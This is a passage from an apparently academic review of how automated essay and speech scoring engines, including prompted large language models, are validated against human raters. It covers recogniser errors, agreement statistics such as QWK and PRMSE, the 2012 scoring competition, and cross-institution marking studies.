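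Progress has not been steady, however. On Indian-accented speech, the same large Whisper model had a word insertion rate of 9.6 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for a smaller Whisper model and at most 3.1 per cent for the newer generation. Inserted words are a particular problem in a test, because a candidate can gain or lose marks for something they never said. A testing body should treat a new recogniser as a change to the scoring engine, even if it is better on average.

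Hesitations are a separate difficulty because developers often design recognisers to omit them for a cleaner transcript. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research in which Whisper transcribed only 56 per cent of disfluent words correctly, and other research in which learners used fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers. McGuire's prompts made Whisper keep more hesitations, but they often also made it add words that were not in the recording. Engines can avoid much of this problem by measuring pauses directly from the audio.

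Some recognition errors carry information about ability. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) reports that a recogniser's average confidence in its transcriptions correlated .66 with human scores on a set of recordings from Speak & Improve, a Cambridge website for practising spoken English. Recognisers tend to make errors on mumbled or badly pronounced speech, which people also tend to find hard to understand. Errors on speech that people understand easily are a problem. A testing body can look for them by asking ordinary listeners to transcribe the same recordings. If the listeners have no difficulty with an accent and the recogniser does, its errors have nothing to do with the construct.

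The testing body can also measure the effect on scores by running its engine once on the recogniser's transcripts and once on human ones, then comparing the scores within each language group. Pearson's 2024 study made a related comparison of reliability, which was .90 for machine speaking scores and .93 for human ones. The small gap is encouraging, but reliability would not reveal a constant penalty for an accent, because someone who loses four points in both halves of a test still gets consistent scores.

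### Scoring the audio directly

A model that works directly on audio does not need a transcript. The best-known early example is wav2vec 2.0, which developers fine-tune much as they do BERT, except that it was pretrained on recorded speech instead of text. *Beyond Modality Limitations* (2025) explains that audio models of this type capture delivery but lose much of the meaning, grammar and word choice. Multimodal language models, which accept both audio and text, might capture both delivery and language.

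Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, tried a speech large language model, Qwen2-Audio, on Linguaskill, a Cambridge test with five parts, including reading aloud and one-minute talks. The prompt listed six descriptions of ability and asked for the letter of the best match. Without fine-tuning, the model's scores correlated .64 with human scores for the whole test, partly because it tended to choose the middle letters. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned it on tests from 31,476 candidates and compared it with wav2vec 2.0 and with a BERT model that used transcripts from a speech recogniser. They also trained versions only on the part where candidates read sentences aloud. The table gives correlations with human scores for the whole test.

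| Model | Input | Trained on each part | Trained on reading aloud only |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Audio | .934 | .847 |
| BERT | Transcript | .942 | .888 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio | .954 | .911 |

The last column is a reason for caution about relying on agreement with human scores. People who read a sentence aloud do not choose its words or grammar, so the training data contained almost nothing about either, yet the scores for the whole test still correlated .911 with human ones. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the model can judge grammar and word use. It could equally mean that learners who pronounce English well usually have good grammar too, so a model that judged only pronunciation would look nearly as accurate. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by having fluent speakers record ungrammatical answers and checking whether their scores fall.

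Even the BERT result depends partly on speech recognition. When candidates read the same sentence aloud, their transcripts differ only where a candidate misread it or the recogniser made an error, yet BERT's scores on that part correlated .77 with human scores. Recogniser errors clearly affected these scores and made them more accurate.

Ma and colleagues' model was also limited to 30 seconds of audio, so they cut each one-minute talk in half, scored the halves separately and averaged the results. The model therefore could not compare the end of a talk with its beginning, although the top description in the prompt rewards "an effective logical structure". Newer designs may remove this limit. *Session-Level Spoken Language Assessment with a Multimodal Foundation Model via Multi-Target Learning* (2025) presents a model that scores the whole session and predicts the score for each part along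 with the overall score.

The loss of named features is harder to repair. As with fine-tuned essay models, nobody can directly see what an audio model relies on, which might include the candidate's accent, the pitch of their voice or the quality of their microphone. A developer can still compare the model's scores with things that are easy to measure, as Gao and colleagues did with the Speak & Improve recordings. The number of words in an answer correlated .66 with human scores and .87 with the scores of a fine-tuned text model. Speaking time correlated .45 with human scores and .71 with the scores of a fine-tuned audio model. Both models had learned that longer answers usually get higher marks, so a candidate might raise their score simply by talking for longer.

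Gao and colleagues then changed what the models aimed for in training:

loss = −ρ(machine, human) + λ ρ(machine, length)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, and training minimises the loss. The first term rewards agreement with raters, and the second penalises correlation with length, more heavily as λ rises. At a λ of about .13, the text model's correlation with word count fell to the level found in human scores, with little drop in accuracy. The audio model needed a λ of about .17, and its accuracy dropped somewhat more.

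The human ratings' correlation with word count (.66) may be slightly too low a target, because random error in the ratings weakens it. If the ratings had a reliability of .75, true scores would correlate about .76 with word count (.66 divided by the square root of .75). The fine-tuned text model would still be well above that, but a prompted language model, Qwen2.5, would not, since its scores correlated .73 with word count. Qwen2.5 also agreed with raters almost as well as the fine-tuned model did (.755 against .761). It had not been trained on these answers, so it could not have learned from them that longer answers score higher. The penalty works only for shortcuts that a developer has thought of and can measure.

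Some developers keep the features and use a language model for only part of the judgement. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) combined measures of speech timing, whose direction was fixed in advance without training on human scores, with a language model's rating of fluency. The combined score correlated .82 with the consensus of a large panel of raters, compared with .62 for a single rater. This is less impressive than the title suggests, because the raters agreed poorly with one another (.39 on average). The average of just three such raters would correlate about .81 with the consensus. Matching three raters is still a good result for a system whose timing measures anyone can inspect.

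### Interaction and argument

Language teachers have long objected that machine-scored speaking tests leave out conversation, which is what people mostly use speech for. Candidates talk to a computer, so they never have to interrupt politely, notice that a listener is lost or defend a point against someone who disagrees. Engines that mostly measure fluency and pronunciation would also give a high score to a confident speaker with a bad argument.

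The question of whether speech-scoring systems can assess argument is becoming easier to answer. SpeechRater has gained features for content and organisation, and Versant now scores opinions. These features are crude, but current language models can follow an argument and explain where it fails. The remaining task is to show that a system's score falls when the argument gets worse and the delivery stays the same.

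Whether a speaking test can measure interaction depends on the task as much as on the scoring engine, since even a human rater cannot judge turn-taking from a monologue. A testing body can narrow its claim to fit such a task, as Pearson does in its Versant documents when it leaves the social side of communication out of the construct. But in the same documents Pearson endorses using Versant scores for decisions about "oral English interaction skills", reasoning that facility predicts success in conversation. That extrapolation needs evidence from real conversations, however accurate the scores are.

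The other remedy is to make candidates converse. The 2026 system with timing measures scored spontaneous dialogue, while Gao and colleagues left dialogue for future work. McGuire mentions projects that combine speech recognition with language models to create characters for conversation practice and assessment. Such characters could bring interaction into cheap, large-scale tests, but recognition errors could then change the conversation itself and so affect the result. If the software transcribes Ana's "old cars" as "all the cars", the character may challenge her to defend a ban she never proposed. Her confused reply will be part of the recording, so a human rater who scores it afterwards will not be able to remove the error.

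## Studies of agreement between machine and human scores

Testing bodies run agreement studies to find out how closely an engine's scores match human scores, because the engine's design shows only what it could measure. In these studies, raters and the engine independently score the same responses, none of which developers used to train the engine. Researchers summarise the paired scores with several statistics, which can give quite different impressions of the same engine.

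### Exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

Suppose a rater and an engine each score 100 essays, and every score is a 2, 3 or 4.

| | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Engine gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 2 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Rater gives 3 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater gives 4 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score from the engine and the human rater, here 70 per cent. It is easy to understand, but on a short scale scorers often match by chance. If the engine's scores were randomly reassigned among the essays, about 40 per cent would still match the rater's.

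QWK allows for luck and also for the size of each disagreement:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

1. The scores differ by one point on 30 essays and never by two, so the observed mean squared difference is 30 × 1² / 100 = .30.
2. With shuffled scores, 50 per cent of essays would differ by one point and 10 per cent by two, so the expected figure is .50 × 1² + .10 × 2² = .90.
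3. QWK is 1 − .30/.90, or about .67.

A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the engine still matches the rater on the same 70 essays but gives a 4 to five of the rater's 2s and a 2 to five of the rater's 4s, exact agreement stays at 70 per cent but QWK falls to .40.

Many studies instead report a correlation, which shows whether two scorers rank essays alike but not whether one scores more generously. An engine that gave every essay one point more than the rater did would have a correlation of 1 but a QWK of only .50 on these essays.

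The standardised mean difference measures generosity directly:

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

Some researchers divide by the pooled standard deviation of both sets of scores instead. In the table both means are exactly 3, so the SMD is 0, although the engine and the rater disagree about 30 essays. Finally, degradation compares the engine with a second rater:

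degradation = QWK between two raters − QWK between the engine and a rater

If the agreement between two raters is .75 and the agreement between the engine and one of them is .67, degradation is .08. Degradation can be negative, because an engine sometimes agrees with a rater better than another rater does.

### Comparing the machine with the true score

All these statistics treat a human rating as the standard, although each rating includes the rater's own error. PRMSE uses the true score instead:

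PRMSE = 1 − MSE(M, T) / var(T)

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares the machine's error in predicting true scores with the error from giving every response the average true score. It is calculated as 1 − MSE/var(T), where MSE is the mean squared difference between the machine's score and the true score T, and var(T) is the variance of the true scores. Perfect prediction gives a PRMSE of 1, and an engine that does no better than giving that average gets 0.

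To estimate PRMSE, a testing body needs two ratings of at least some of the responses. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1.00, the mean squared difference between two raters is .60, and the mean squared difference between the machine and a single rating is .44. Each rater contributes half of the .60, so the variance of one rater's error is .30.

1. The machine cannot anticipate a rater's random error, so that error simply adds to the difference between them. The machine's error against the true score is .44 − .30 = .14.
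2. The variance of the true scores is 1.00 − .30 = .70.
3. PRMSE is 1 − .14/.70 = .80.

The same machine explains only 56 per cent (1 − .44/1.00) of the variance in single ratings. The difference between this and the 80 per cent for true scores comes entirely from the raters. But a true score is still an average of human judgements, so it includes any error that raters share.

PRMSE falls if the engine ranks responses differently from the true scores, if it is too generous or severe on average, or if its scores are too spread out or too bunched. The last two problems are easy to fix, because developers can shift and rescale the scores after training. The ranking is harder to fix because it depends on what the engine measures and on the ratings in its training data.

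### Where the thresholds come from

In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer published the thresholds that testing bodies still commonly use to evaluate automated scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists them as a quadratic weighted kappa or correlation with human scores of at least .70, a drop of less than .10 from the agreement between human raters, and a standardized mean difference from human scores below .15.

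The .70 threshold comes from squaring a correlation, which gives the share of variance two sets of scores have in common. The square of .70 is .49, so an engine that just meets the threshold accounts for about half of the variance in the human ratings. This does not mean it scores half of the essays correctly. Test specialists also often treat .70 as the lowest desirable reliability for human raters.

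Requiring an engine to account for about half of the variation in human ratings is a convention, and how hard it is to meet depends on the raters. Suppose an engine's scores correlate exactly .70 with single ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of .90, the engine's PRMSE can be at most .49/.90, or about .54, which is poor. If their reliability is .60, it could be as high as .49/.60, or about .82. The .70 rule is therefore lenient when raters are consistent. The degradation rule corrects this, since an engine at .70 fails it badly when two raters' scores correlate at .90. But nothing corrects the .70 rule's strictness when raters are inconsistent, so a testing body could reject a good engine because its raters are unreliable.

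PRMSE avoids this problem, so the .70 threshold could naturally be applied to it. Casabianca and colleagues tested that idea on a two-point question from an English test for school pupils, which asked them to describe a picture. The engine's scores had a PRMSE of .986. The researchers degraded these scores in different ways and recalculated the written-language results of 11,532 pupils, on the full test and on a version with half as many questions. The table shows how far the results differed from those based on human scores.

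| Change to the engine's scores | PRMSE | Typical difference, full test | Typical difference, short test | Pupils at the same level, short test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .99 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 98.8% |
| Stretched scale | .68 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 98.7% |
| Large shift in the mean | .66 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 92.2% |
| Random noise | .60 | 7.4 | 16.1 | 95.8% |
| More random noise | .46 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 90.0% |

The standard deviation of the results was about 60 points on the full test and about 70 on the short one. Stretching the scale and adding noise both lowered PRMSE below .70, but only adding noise changed pupils' results much. The test's scaling procedure re-estimates each question's difficulty, so it can correct for much of a uniform change in the scores, but it cannot remove noise. Shifting the mean had little effect on typical results but moved many pupils across the boundary between two levels on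 the short test.

The results also depended on how much of the test the machine scored. This question carried less than 5 per cent of the points on the full test and about 9 per cent on the short one, where even a PRMSE of about .90 allowed noticeable differences. The researchers therefore did not propose a single cut-off. They suggested avoiding scores with a PRMSE below .70 unless other evidence supports them. Between .70 and about .95, they suggested basing the decision on the machine's share of the total, the stakes and the rest of the validity evidence. Their simulation used one unusually well-scored question, so the figures in the table would probably differ for other questions.

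### The 2012 competition and Perelman's critique

The best-known agreement study led to a dispute about which human score a machine should have to match. In April 2012 Mark Shermis, an education dean at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner presented a comparison of scoring engines from nine vendors, part of a competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. The comparison used 4,343 responses, in eight sets, from school tests in six American states. Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones. The press was less cautious, and *Inside Higher Ed* ran the headline "A Win for the Robo-Readers".

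Les Perelman of MIT argued in Kelly-Riley, Macklin and Whithaus's *Considering Students, Teachers, and Writing Assessment* that Shermis and Hamner's data did not support their conclusion. His most damaging point was that they had held people and machines to different standards by comparing the two human raters with each other but each engine with a "resolved" score, which the states had derived from the ratings. In four of the eight sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two ratings.

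If one rater gives a response a 3 and the other gives it a 4, the resolved score is 4. An engine that has learned to round up matches that score, while the two raters count as disagreeing. In one of these sets, the raters' averages were 2.31 and 2.35, and the average resolved score was 2.51. The engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54, close to the average of the resolved scores, which neither rater was trying to match.

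Resolved scores based on the sum of two ratings favour the engines, although Perelman thought they did not put the raters at a disadvantage. They do not distort the averages, but a sum of two ratings is more reliable than one rating. In the first set, the two raters' scores correlated .73, so an engine whose scores matched the true scores exactly would correlate about .85 with one rating and about .92 with the sum. The median engine's correlation of .80 with the sum therefore does not show that it scored better than a second rater, whose .73 came from comparison with a single rating.

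One set allowed a fair comparison between the second rater and the engines, because the resolved score was the first rater's score. For ideas and organisation, the second rater matched that score exactly 76 per cent of the time, and the engines matched it 55 to 70 per cent of the time. The second rater's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was .80, and the engines' ranged from .62 to .74. The second rater also had a higher QWK than every engine for grammar and spelling.

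Perelman also objected that half of the sets did not test writing. Their rubrics rewarded understanding of a passage, and the responses in five of the eight sets averaged fewer than 175 words. The organisers had removed the paragraph breaks from all the essays, so no engine could use them to judge structure. Shermis and Hamner reported 405 machine results without any significance tests, so some engines could have looked good by chance. Eleven months later, Shermis told a reporter that the vendors had agreed to take part only if there were no such tests.

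The critique shows that the study could not support its main claim, but not that raters were better on the other seven sets, where the comparison was uneven. On the set with the longest essays and widest scale, for example, two raters matched exactly 29 per cent of the time and the median engine matched the resolved score 16 per cent of the time, but the median engine had the higher QWK, .68 against .61. Perelman cites evidence that QWK tends to rise as a scale gets longer, so values from these eight sets should not be compared directly with one another.

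### A prompted GPT-4 against e-rater

Casabianca and colleagues compared e-rater and GPT-4 with the same ratings, which avoided the problem of unequal standards. They used answers to 14 writing questions from the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for applicants to teacher training. They gave GPT-4 each question, the rubric and the answer, with no scored examples, and asked for a score and three reasons. The table gives QWK.

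| Test | Responses | GPT-4 and rater | e-rater and rater | GPT-4 and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | .76 | .88 | .76 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | .67 | .84 | .62 |
| TOEFL | 246 | .55 | .60 | .54 |

GPT-4 reached the .70 threshold only on the GRE, and e-rater missed it on TOEFL. But ETS had trained e-rater on human ratings, while GPT-4 had only the rubric as a guide to the scale. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4's median score was a point higher than the rater's for essays the rater scored 1, 2 or 3, and a point lower for those scored 6. A developer with some rated essays could correct part of this by rescaling the scores, but that would not have closed the gap, because e-rater also ranked the essays more as raters did. Its correlation with human ratings was higher on all three tests (.87 against .82 on the GRE, .85 against .71 on Praxis and .67 against .61 on TOEFL).

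On TOEFL, GPT-4's scores still reflected something in the raters' judgements that e-rater's did not, though e-rater's reflected more that GPT-4's did not. The researchers calculated partial correlations, which show how strongly two sets of scores are related once a third is held constant. GPT-4's scores correlated .32 with the raters' when e-rater's were held constant, and e-rater's correlated .48 with the raters' when GPT-4's were held constant.

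This suggested averaging scores from different sources. Some essays had two human ratings, so the researchers could check each average against a second rater whose score was not included in it. The table gives correlations with that rater.

| Score | GRE | Praxis Core | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | .90 | .94 | .70 |
| e-rater | .83 | .80 | .68 |
| GPT-4 | .85 | .53 | .79 |
| Average of e-rater and GPT-4 | .87 | .75 | .84 |
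| Average of first rater and e-rater | .91 | .92 | .78 |
| Average of first rater and GPT-4 | .90 | .82 | .83 |
| Average of all three | .91 | .88 | .85 |

On TOEFL, adding the first rater to the two engines raised the correlation only from .84 to .85, which suggests the rater could be dropped on that test. On Praxis, where raters agreed very closely, the two engines together had a correlation of only .75, compared with .94 for the first rater, and adding GPT-4 to e-rater made the scores worse. Averaging helps most when raters are inconsistent, because there is more random error to remove.

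The TOEFL result also comes from only 123 essays, so a sample correlation of .70 is consistent with a population correlation of roughly .60 to .78. GPT-4's correlation with human scores was .79 in this sample but .61 in a sample of 339 TOEFL essays, a larger difference than chance would readily produce. The essays with two ratings may have been unusual in some way.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text mentions 1,581 responses, while the three main analyses cover 1,172, 1,261 and 667, and a summary of the evidence gives slightly different QWK values from the main results. Small differences in these numbers should not count as evidence. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that they would keep e-rater and use GPT-4's scores only in combination with other scores. They tried only one prompt and one model, a 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompt also told the model to give a 0 to any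 answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher, a standard that none of the tests uses.

### Agreement across models and settings

Later studies show how much agreement depends on the setting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from .00 to .97, and many values were below .70. Results could vary as much within a study as between studies. In one study, QWK ranged from .03 to .59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

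Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some researchers reported only their best result and others reported every result. An average would also have been a poor guide to current models, since GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while only three used Gemini. Agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and examples, and when researchers used standard public collections of essays instead of ordinary classroom work. The essays from the 2012 competition, one such collection, have been online with their scores for years, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make agreement higher than on a new test.

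Low agreement may also come from the human scores. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark 67 psychology projects by Italian master's students and found low agreement with the human marks for every model. The human marks averaged 26 out of 30 and left little variation to predict. Nobody had recorded which rater gave which mark, so there was no way to check whether the raters agreed.

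A model's average mark can be close to that of human raters even when their marks for individual projects differ widely. In one study, a DeepSeek model gave a mean mark of 26.8, against 26.3 for the human raters, but its marks had almost no correlation with theirs and so were nearly useless for telling good projects from weak ones.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* that models mostly marked higher than people. They gave 50 first-year biology essays from a British university to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, prompting each model in four ways. The human marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. In seven of the eight combinations the model's average was higher, by up to 7.3 marks, although one of these differences was not statistically significant. In the eighth it was 3.6 marks lower. The models' marks were highest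 when they marked all the essays in one long chat. Showing them human marks for other essays, with or without feedback, helped only a little.

A more serious problem was that the models barely distinguished between essays. Kay and colleagues estimated that the models would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Some of this bunching would happen with any engine, because each essay had only one marker and the researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, so some of those at the top were probably marked generously. If the human marks had a reliability of .70, a perfect engine's marks would rise by about .7 for each extra human mark. The models' marks rose by about .04, which unreliable marking cannot explain.

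Other comparisons showed the same tendency in milder form. According to the University of Cambridge (2026), AI systems put essays in the same broad grade band as human examiners between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. They also scored the best work too low and the weakest too high. TUM's *AI as Essay Grader* reports that models often matched teachers on spelling, punctuation and expression but had trouble assessing structure, plot logic and the main part of the essay.

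The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any of these and should be better at judging structure and content. It is less certain that they will match a university's marks more closely, because that also depends on applying the university's level of strictness. GPT-5.1 Instant did no better on this than GPT-4o. Developers can fit a model to the local standard with scored examples, fine-tuning or rescaling, but they need new human scores to check whether it worked.

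### Errors that agreement statistics miss

Close agreement with raters does not show that an engine responds to the qualities that raters care about. On TOEFL, GPT-4 and e-rater agreed with raters about equally well, but they gave the same score as each other on only half of the essays. At least one of them must often have responded to something other than what the raters noticed. The University of Cambridge reported that the AI systems in its comparison were "oversensitive to linguistic features" and gave higher marks for length, range of vocabulary and complex sentences.

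The statistics also do not distinguish random from systematic errors. The engine in the PRMSE example had a mean squared error of .14 against the true score, which gave a PRMSE of .80. It would have had the same values if it had scored every essay about .37 points too high or too low at random. It would also have had them if it had given 86 per cent of essays their exact true score and scored the other 14 per cent, all of which opened with an anecdote, one point too low.

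If anecdotes are equally common in good and bad essays, the engine that penalises them passes every threshold. Its quadratic weighted kappa with a human rater is about .76, compared with .70 between two human raters, so degradation is negative. The standardised mean difference between its scores and the human scores is −.14, just inside the limit.

Random errors partly cancel out over several essays, but if an engine scores essays that open with an anecdote a point too low, a candidate who always opens that way loses a point on every essay. Averaging the engine's score with a human rater's would only halve the penalty. To find the fault, the testing body would have to sort the disagreements between the engine and the raters by type of essay, or remove the anecdotes and score the essays again.

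## Studies across tasks, tests and outside measures

An agreement study covers only the questions and candidates in its sample. An engine that matches raters on 1,000 essays about banning cars may not match them on next year's topic. Agreement also does not show whether the engine's scores predict how well people write outside the test as accurately as raters' scores do. Testing bodies therefore try engines on new tasks and compare the engines' scores with other measures of the same ability.

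### Models for one question and models for many

Test specialists call an essay question a prompt. Barkaoui and Woodworth define a prompt-specific model as one that developers configure for essays on particular questions, and a generic model as one that applies to essays on any question. Joanna Williamson adds domain-adaptive models, which developers train on responses to several related tasks.

A prompt-specific model can use clues that apply to only one question. If good essays on banning cars tend to mention buses and delivery vans, the model can learn to reward those words, which would be useless for scoring an essay on school uniforms. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, cite a 2015 study in which features tied to one task worked better on that task but transferred badly to others. They also cite Jin and colleagues (2018), who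 measured a drop of .225 in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) when a model could not rely on the question, enough to take an engine from .80 to .575. Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which prompt-specific models still tended to beat generic ones.

A prompt-specific model needs scored essays for every question, and few programmes that keep changing their questions have enough. The French test that Wilkens and colleagues studied had 27,683 usable essays on 852 questions, or about 32 essays per question.

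### Designs for testing transfer

Developers can check whether a generic model transfers to new questions by training it on nine questions, testing it on a tenth, and repeating this until each question has been held out once. The number of questions then matters more than the number of essays, because 10,000 essays on four questions are a sample of only four questions. Developers should also report results for each question, since an average QWK of .75 can include one question at .55.

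Another design compares scores on two essays by the same person. In 2012 David Williamson and his colleagues asked testing bodies to check whether an engine's scores on one form of a test predict human scores on another. Human scores on one form predict those on another only moderately well. Bennett and Zhang cite a 1996 study of the GRE writing test in which two ratings of the same essay correlated at .77 to .80, while ratings of two essays by the same person correlated at .55.

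Weigle (2011), in *Validation of Automated Scores of TOEFL iBT Tasks*, compared essays that the same people wrote on different questions and found e-rater more consistent than individual raters. E-rater may make fewer random errors, but an engine that scored only length would be consistent too. Correlating the engine's score on one essay with a rater's score on the other would help to separate these explanations. For example, raters' scores on the two essays might correlate .55 and the engine's scores .75. If the engine's score on the first essay correlates .60 with a rater's score on the second, it predicts that score better than a rater's score on the first essay does, so some of the engine's extra consistency must come from qualities that raters reward. If that correlation is .45, the extra consistency comes mostly from something else.

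Developers can also train an engine to predict how raters would score a candidate's other essays. *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* compares two training targets, raters' scores on a candidate's two essays and their scores on two essays the same candidate wrote for a parallel form of the test. The two targets lead to somewhat different scoring procedures. E-rater's vocabulary features are inconsistent across a candidate's essays, so they should count for less when the target is a parallel form. A university would probably prefer that target because it wants to know how applicants will write on other topics.

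### New essays in a French certification test

Wilkens and colleagues studied the TCF, a French test that people take for purposes including citizenship and immigration to Canada. Raters place each essay on one of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. The researchers built eight neural models from 27,683 essays with two ratings each. In the best model, a second program took in the predictions of a fine-tuned French relative of BERT, along with measured features such as error rates. They also tried their models on 961 further essays, each rated by 9 to 55 people.

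| Scorer | QWK, first collection | Exact agreement | QWK, new essays | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | .89 | 60% | .92 | 67% |
| Single human raters | .91 | 75% | .88 and .89 | 59% and 65% |

Engines usually do worse on new essays, but this one did better, probably because the reference scores were better. In the first collection, each rater's own score helped to set the reference, which made the raters look accurate. The new essays each had nine or more raters, so no single rater had much influence on the reference, and the engine outperformed both raters the researchers drew at random for each essay.

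This is good evidence that the model works on new essays from the same test. The researchers also found no substantial differences between versions of the test for different purposes, such as the Canadian one. However, they did not test the model separately on questions missing from its training data, and they list the constant renewal of questions among the things the testing body must monitor. The model may well work on new questions, because it was trained on 852 and can't depend much on any one of them. The researchers could check this by setting aside 50 questions and retraining the model.

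### The same models at three universities

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues tested transfer between institutions (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026). They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, without giving the models scored examples. They tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the version with the smallest error for each model, and used it on the rest. The table gives QWK between the models' marks and the universities' own.

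| University | Assignments tested | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | .49 | .48 | .61 | .62 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | .33 | .32 | .28 | .35 |
| Nottingham | 138 | .41 | .38 | .35 | .42 |

Of the models, GPT agreed best with the marks at Cambridge and worst at the other two universities. The best prompt also varied by university. Gemini did best without a rubric across all the assignments, but best with the full rubric at Cambridge. When the researchers ranked the 27 prompts separately at each university, the rankings were on average unrelated. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the Cambridge ranking was based on only 27 assignments.

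Like the models Kay and colleagues tested, these three bunch their marks in the middle of the scale, so they might be more accurate where most students get middling marks. Corsi and colleagues checked this by comparing the average error of the combined marks, which was 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. The different mix of marks explained only about 0.4 points of the 3.1-point gap, and the other 88 per cent arose among assignments in the same grade band. For work the universities had marked in the 60s, the error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

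The researchers conclude that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, but a difference in the human marking could also explain the numbers. Each assignment had only one final mark, so nobody knows how reliable the marks were at each university. Earlier British studies found correlations between psychology markers from .47 to .93. If the marks had a reliability of .90 at Cambridge and .47 at Manchester Metropolitan, Claude's rank correlations with them, .63 and .43, would correspond to about .67 and .63 with the true scores, and most of the gap would disappear. A second, independent mark on even 100 assignments at each university would have shown whether marker reliability differed in this way.

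The same doubt applies to the finding that all three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues interpret this as a fault the models share, but accurate models would also appear to err together whenever the human mark was wrong.

Unreliable marks alone can't explain the bunching, however. When two human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3, whereas even a reliability of .47 would shrink the difference only to about 4.7. The researchers had to stretch the combined marks by a factor of 2.1 at Cambridge and 1.4 at Nottingham, so a correction fitted at one would have been wrong for the other. Stronger models have since replaced these three, but they would need the same local check.

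### Whether evidence carries over from one programme to another

Bennett and Zhang tie a validity argument to a testing programme, not to an engine, partly because scoring depends on the rest of the test. For example, if the screen lets candidates add tables and bulleted lists, an engine built for plain paragraphs may misread their essays. Human raters' scores may also mean different things in programmes with different tasks or candidates.

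The alternative is to use one general model for every task. This would spare each programme the cost of building its own engine, and it may be the only practical choice for English exam boards, which rarely have scored answers for training. If a model has marked essays well in 20 programmes, making the next programme start from nothing seems wasteful.

Corsi and colleagues reject that reasoning, writing that validation elsewhere, however rigorous, "licenses nothing locally". This goes too far. In their own study, every model bunched its marks at every university, so a fourth university could reasonably expect the same and check for it first. Evidence from elsewhere can also rule out weak models and show which prompts are worth trying. It is a much weaker reason to trust a particular score, because an engine can succeed in one place thanks to clear questions or consistent markers that another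 place lacks.

Bennett and Zhang's claim is about evidence, so programmes can still share software. Twenty programmes could use the same model if each checked it against its own careful human scores. They would save on development but would still have to pay for the human scoring. An exam board that uses each question only once could check the model on past papers with similar questions, then monitor a sample of live scripts. Williamson expects AI marking to be more viable for qualifications that repeat similar tasks with similar candidates, because repetition justifies the investment in evidence.

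### Correlations with other measures

Testers compare scores with other measures to collect convergent evidence, which shows that the scores correlate well with measures of the same or a closely related ability, and discriminant evidence, which shows that they correlate less with measures of different abilities. In the 1996 GRE study, raters' essay scores typically correlated .53 with the test's verbal section and −.01 with its mathematics section, as one would expect of a writing score.

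An engine's scores should correlate with other measures in the same pattern as the raters' scores do. If they correlated more strongly than the raters' scores with a multiple-choice grammar test, and less strongly with grades on term papers, the engine would probably be giving grammar too much weight. Corsi and colleagues found a similar mismatch using measures of the assignments' own text. Sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

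Weigle compared e-rater with human raters by correlating their scores on TOEFL essays with students' assessments of their own writing, their instructors' assessments, and independent ratings of writing the students had done outside the test. The correlations were moderate but consistent, and e-rater's differed little from the raters'. In 2012 Ramineni and colleagues also included correlations with external measures when they evaluated prompt-specific and generic versions of e-rater for TOEFL.

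A machine can correlate with an outside measure as strongly as raters do and still measure writing less well, because its greater consistency raises its correlations with other measures. Suppose both sets of scores on a single essay correlate .40 with lecturers' judgements, and the reliability of the scores across essays by the same person is .55 for the raters and .75 for the machine. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability gives .54 for the raters and .46 for the machine, so the raters are judging something closer to what the lecturers value. On a test with four essays, the correlations would be about .49 for the raters and .44 for the machine, a difference that does not appear with one essay.

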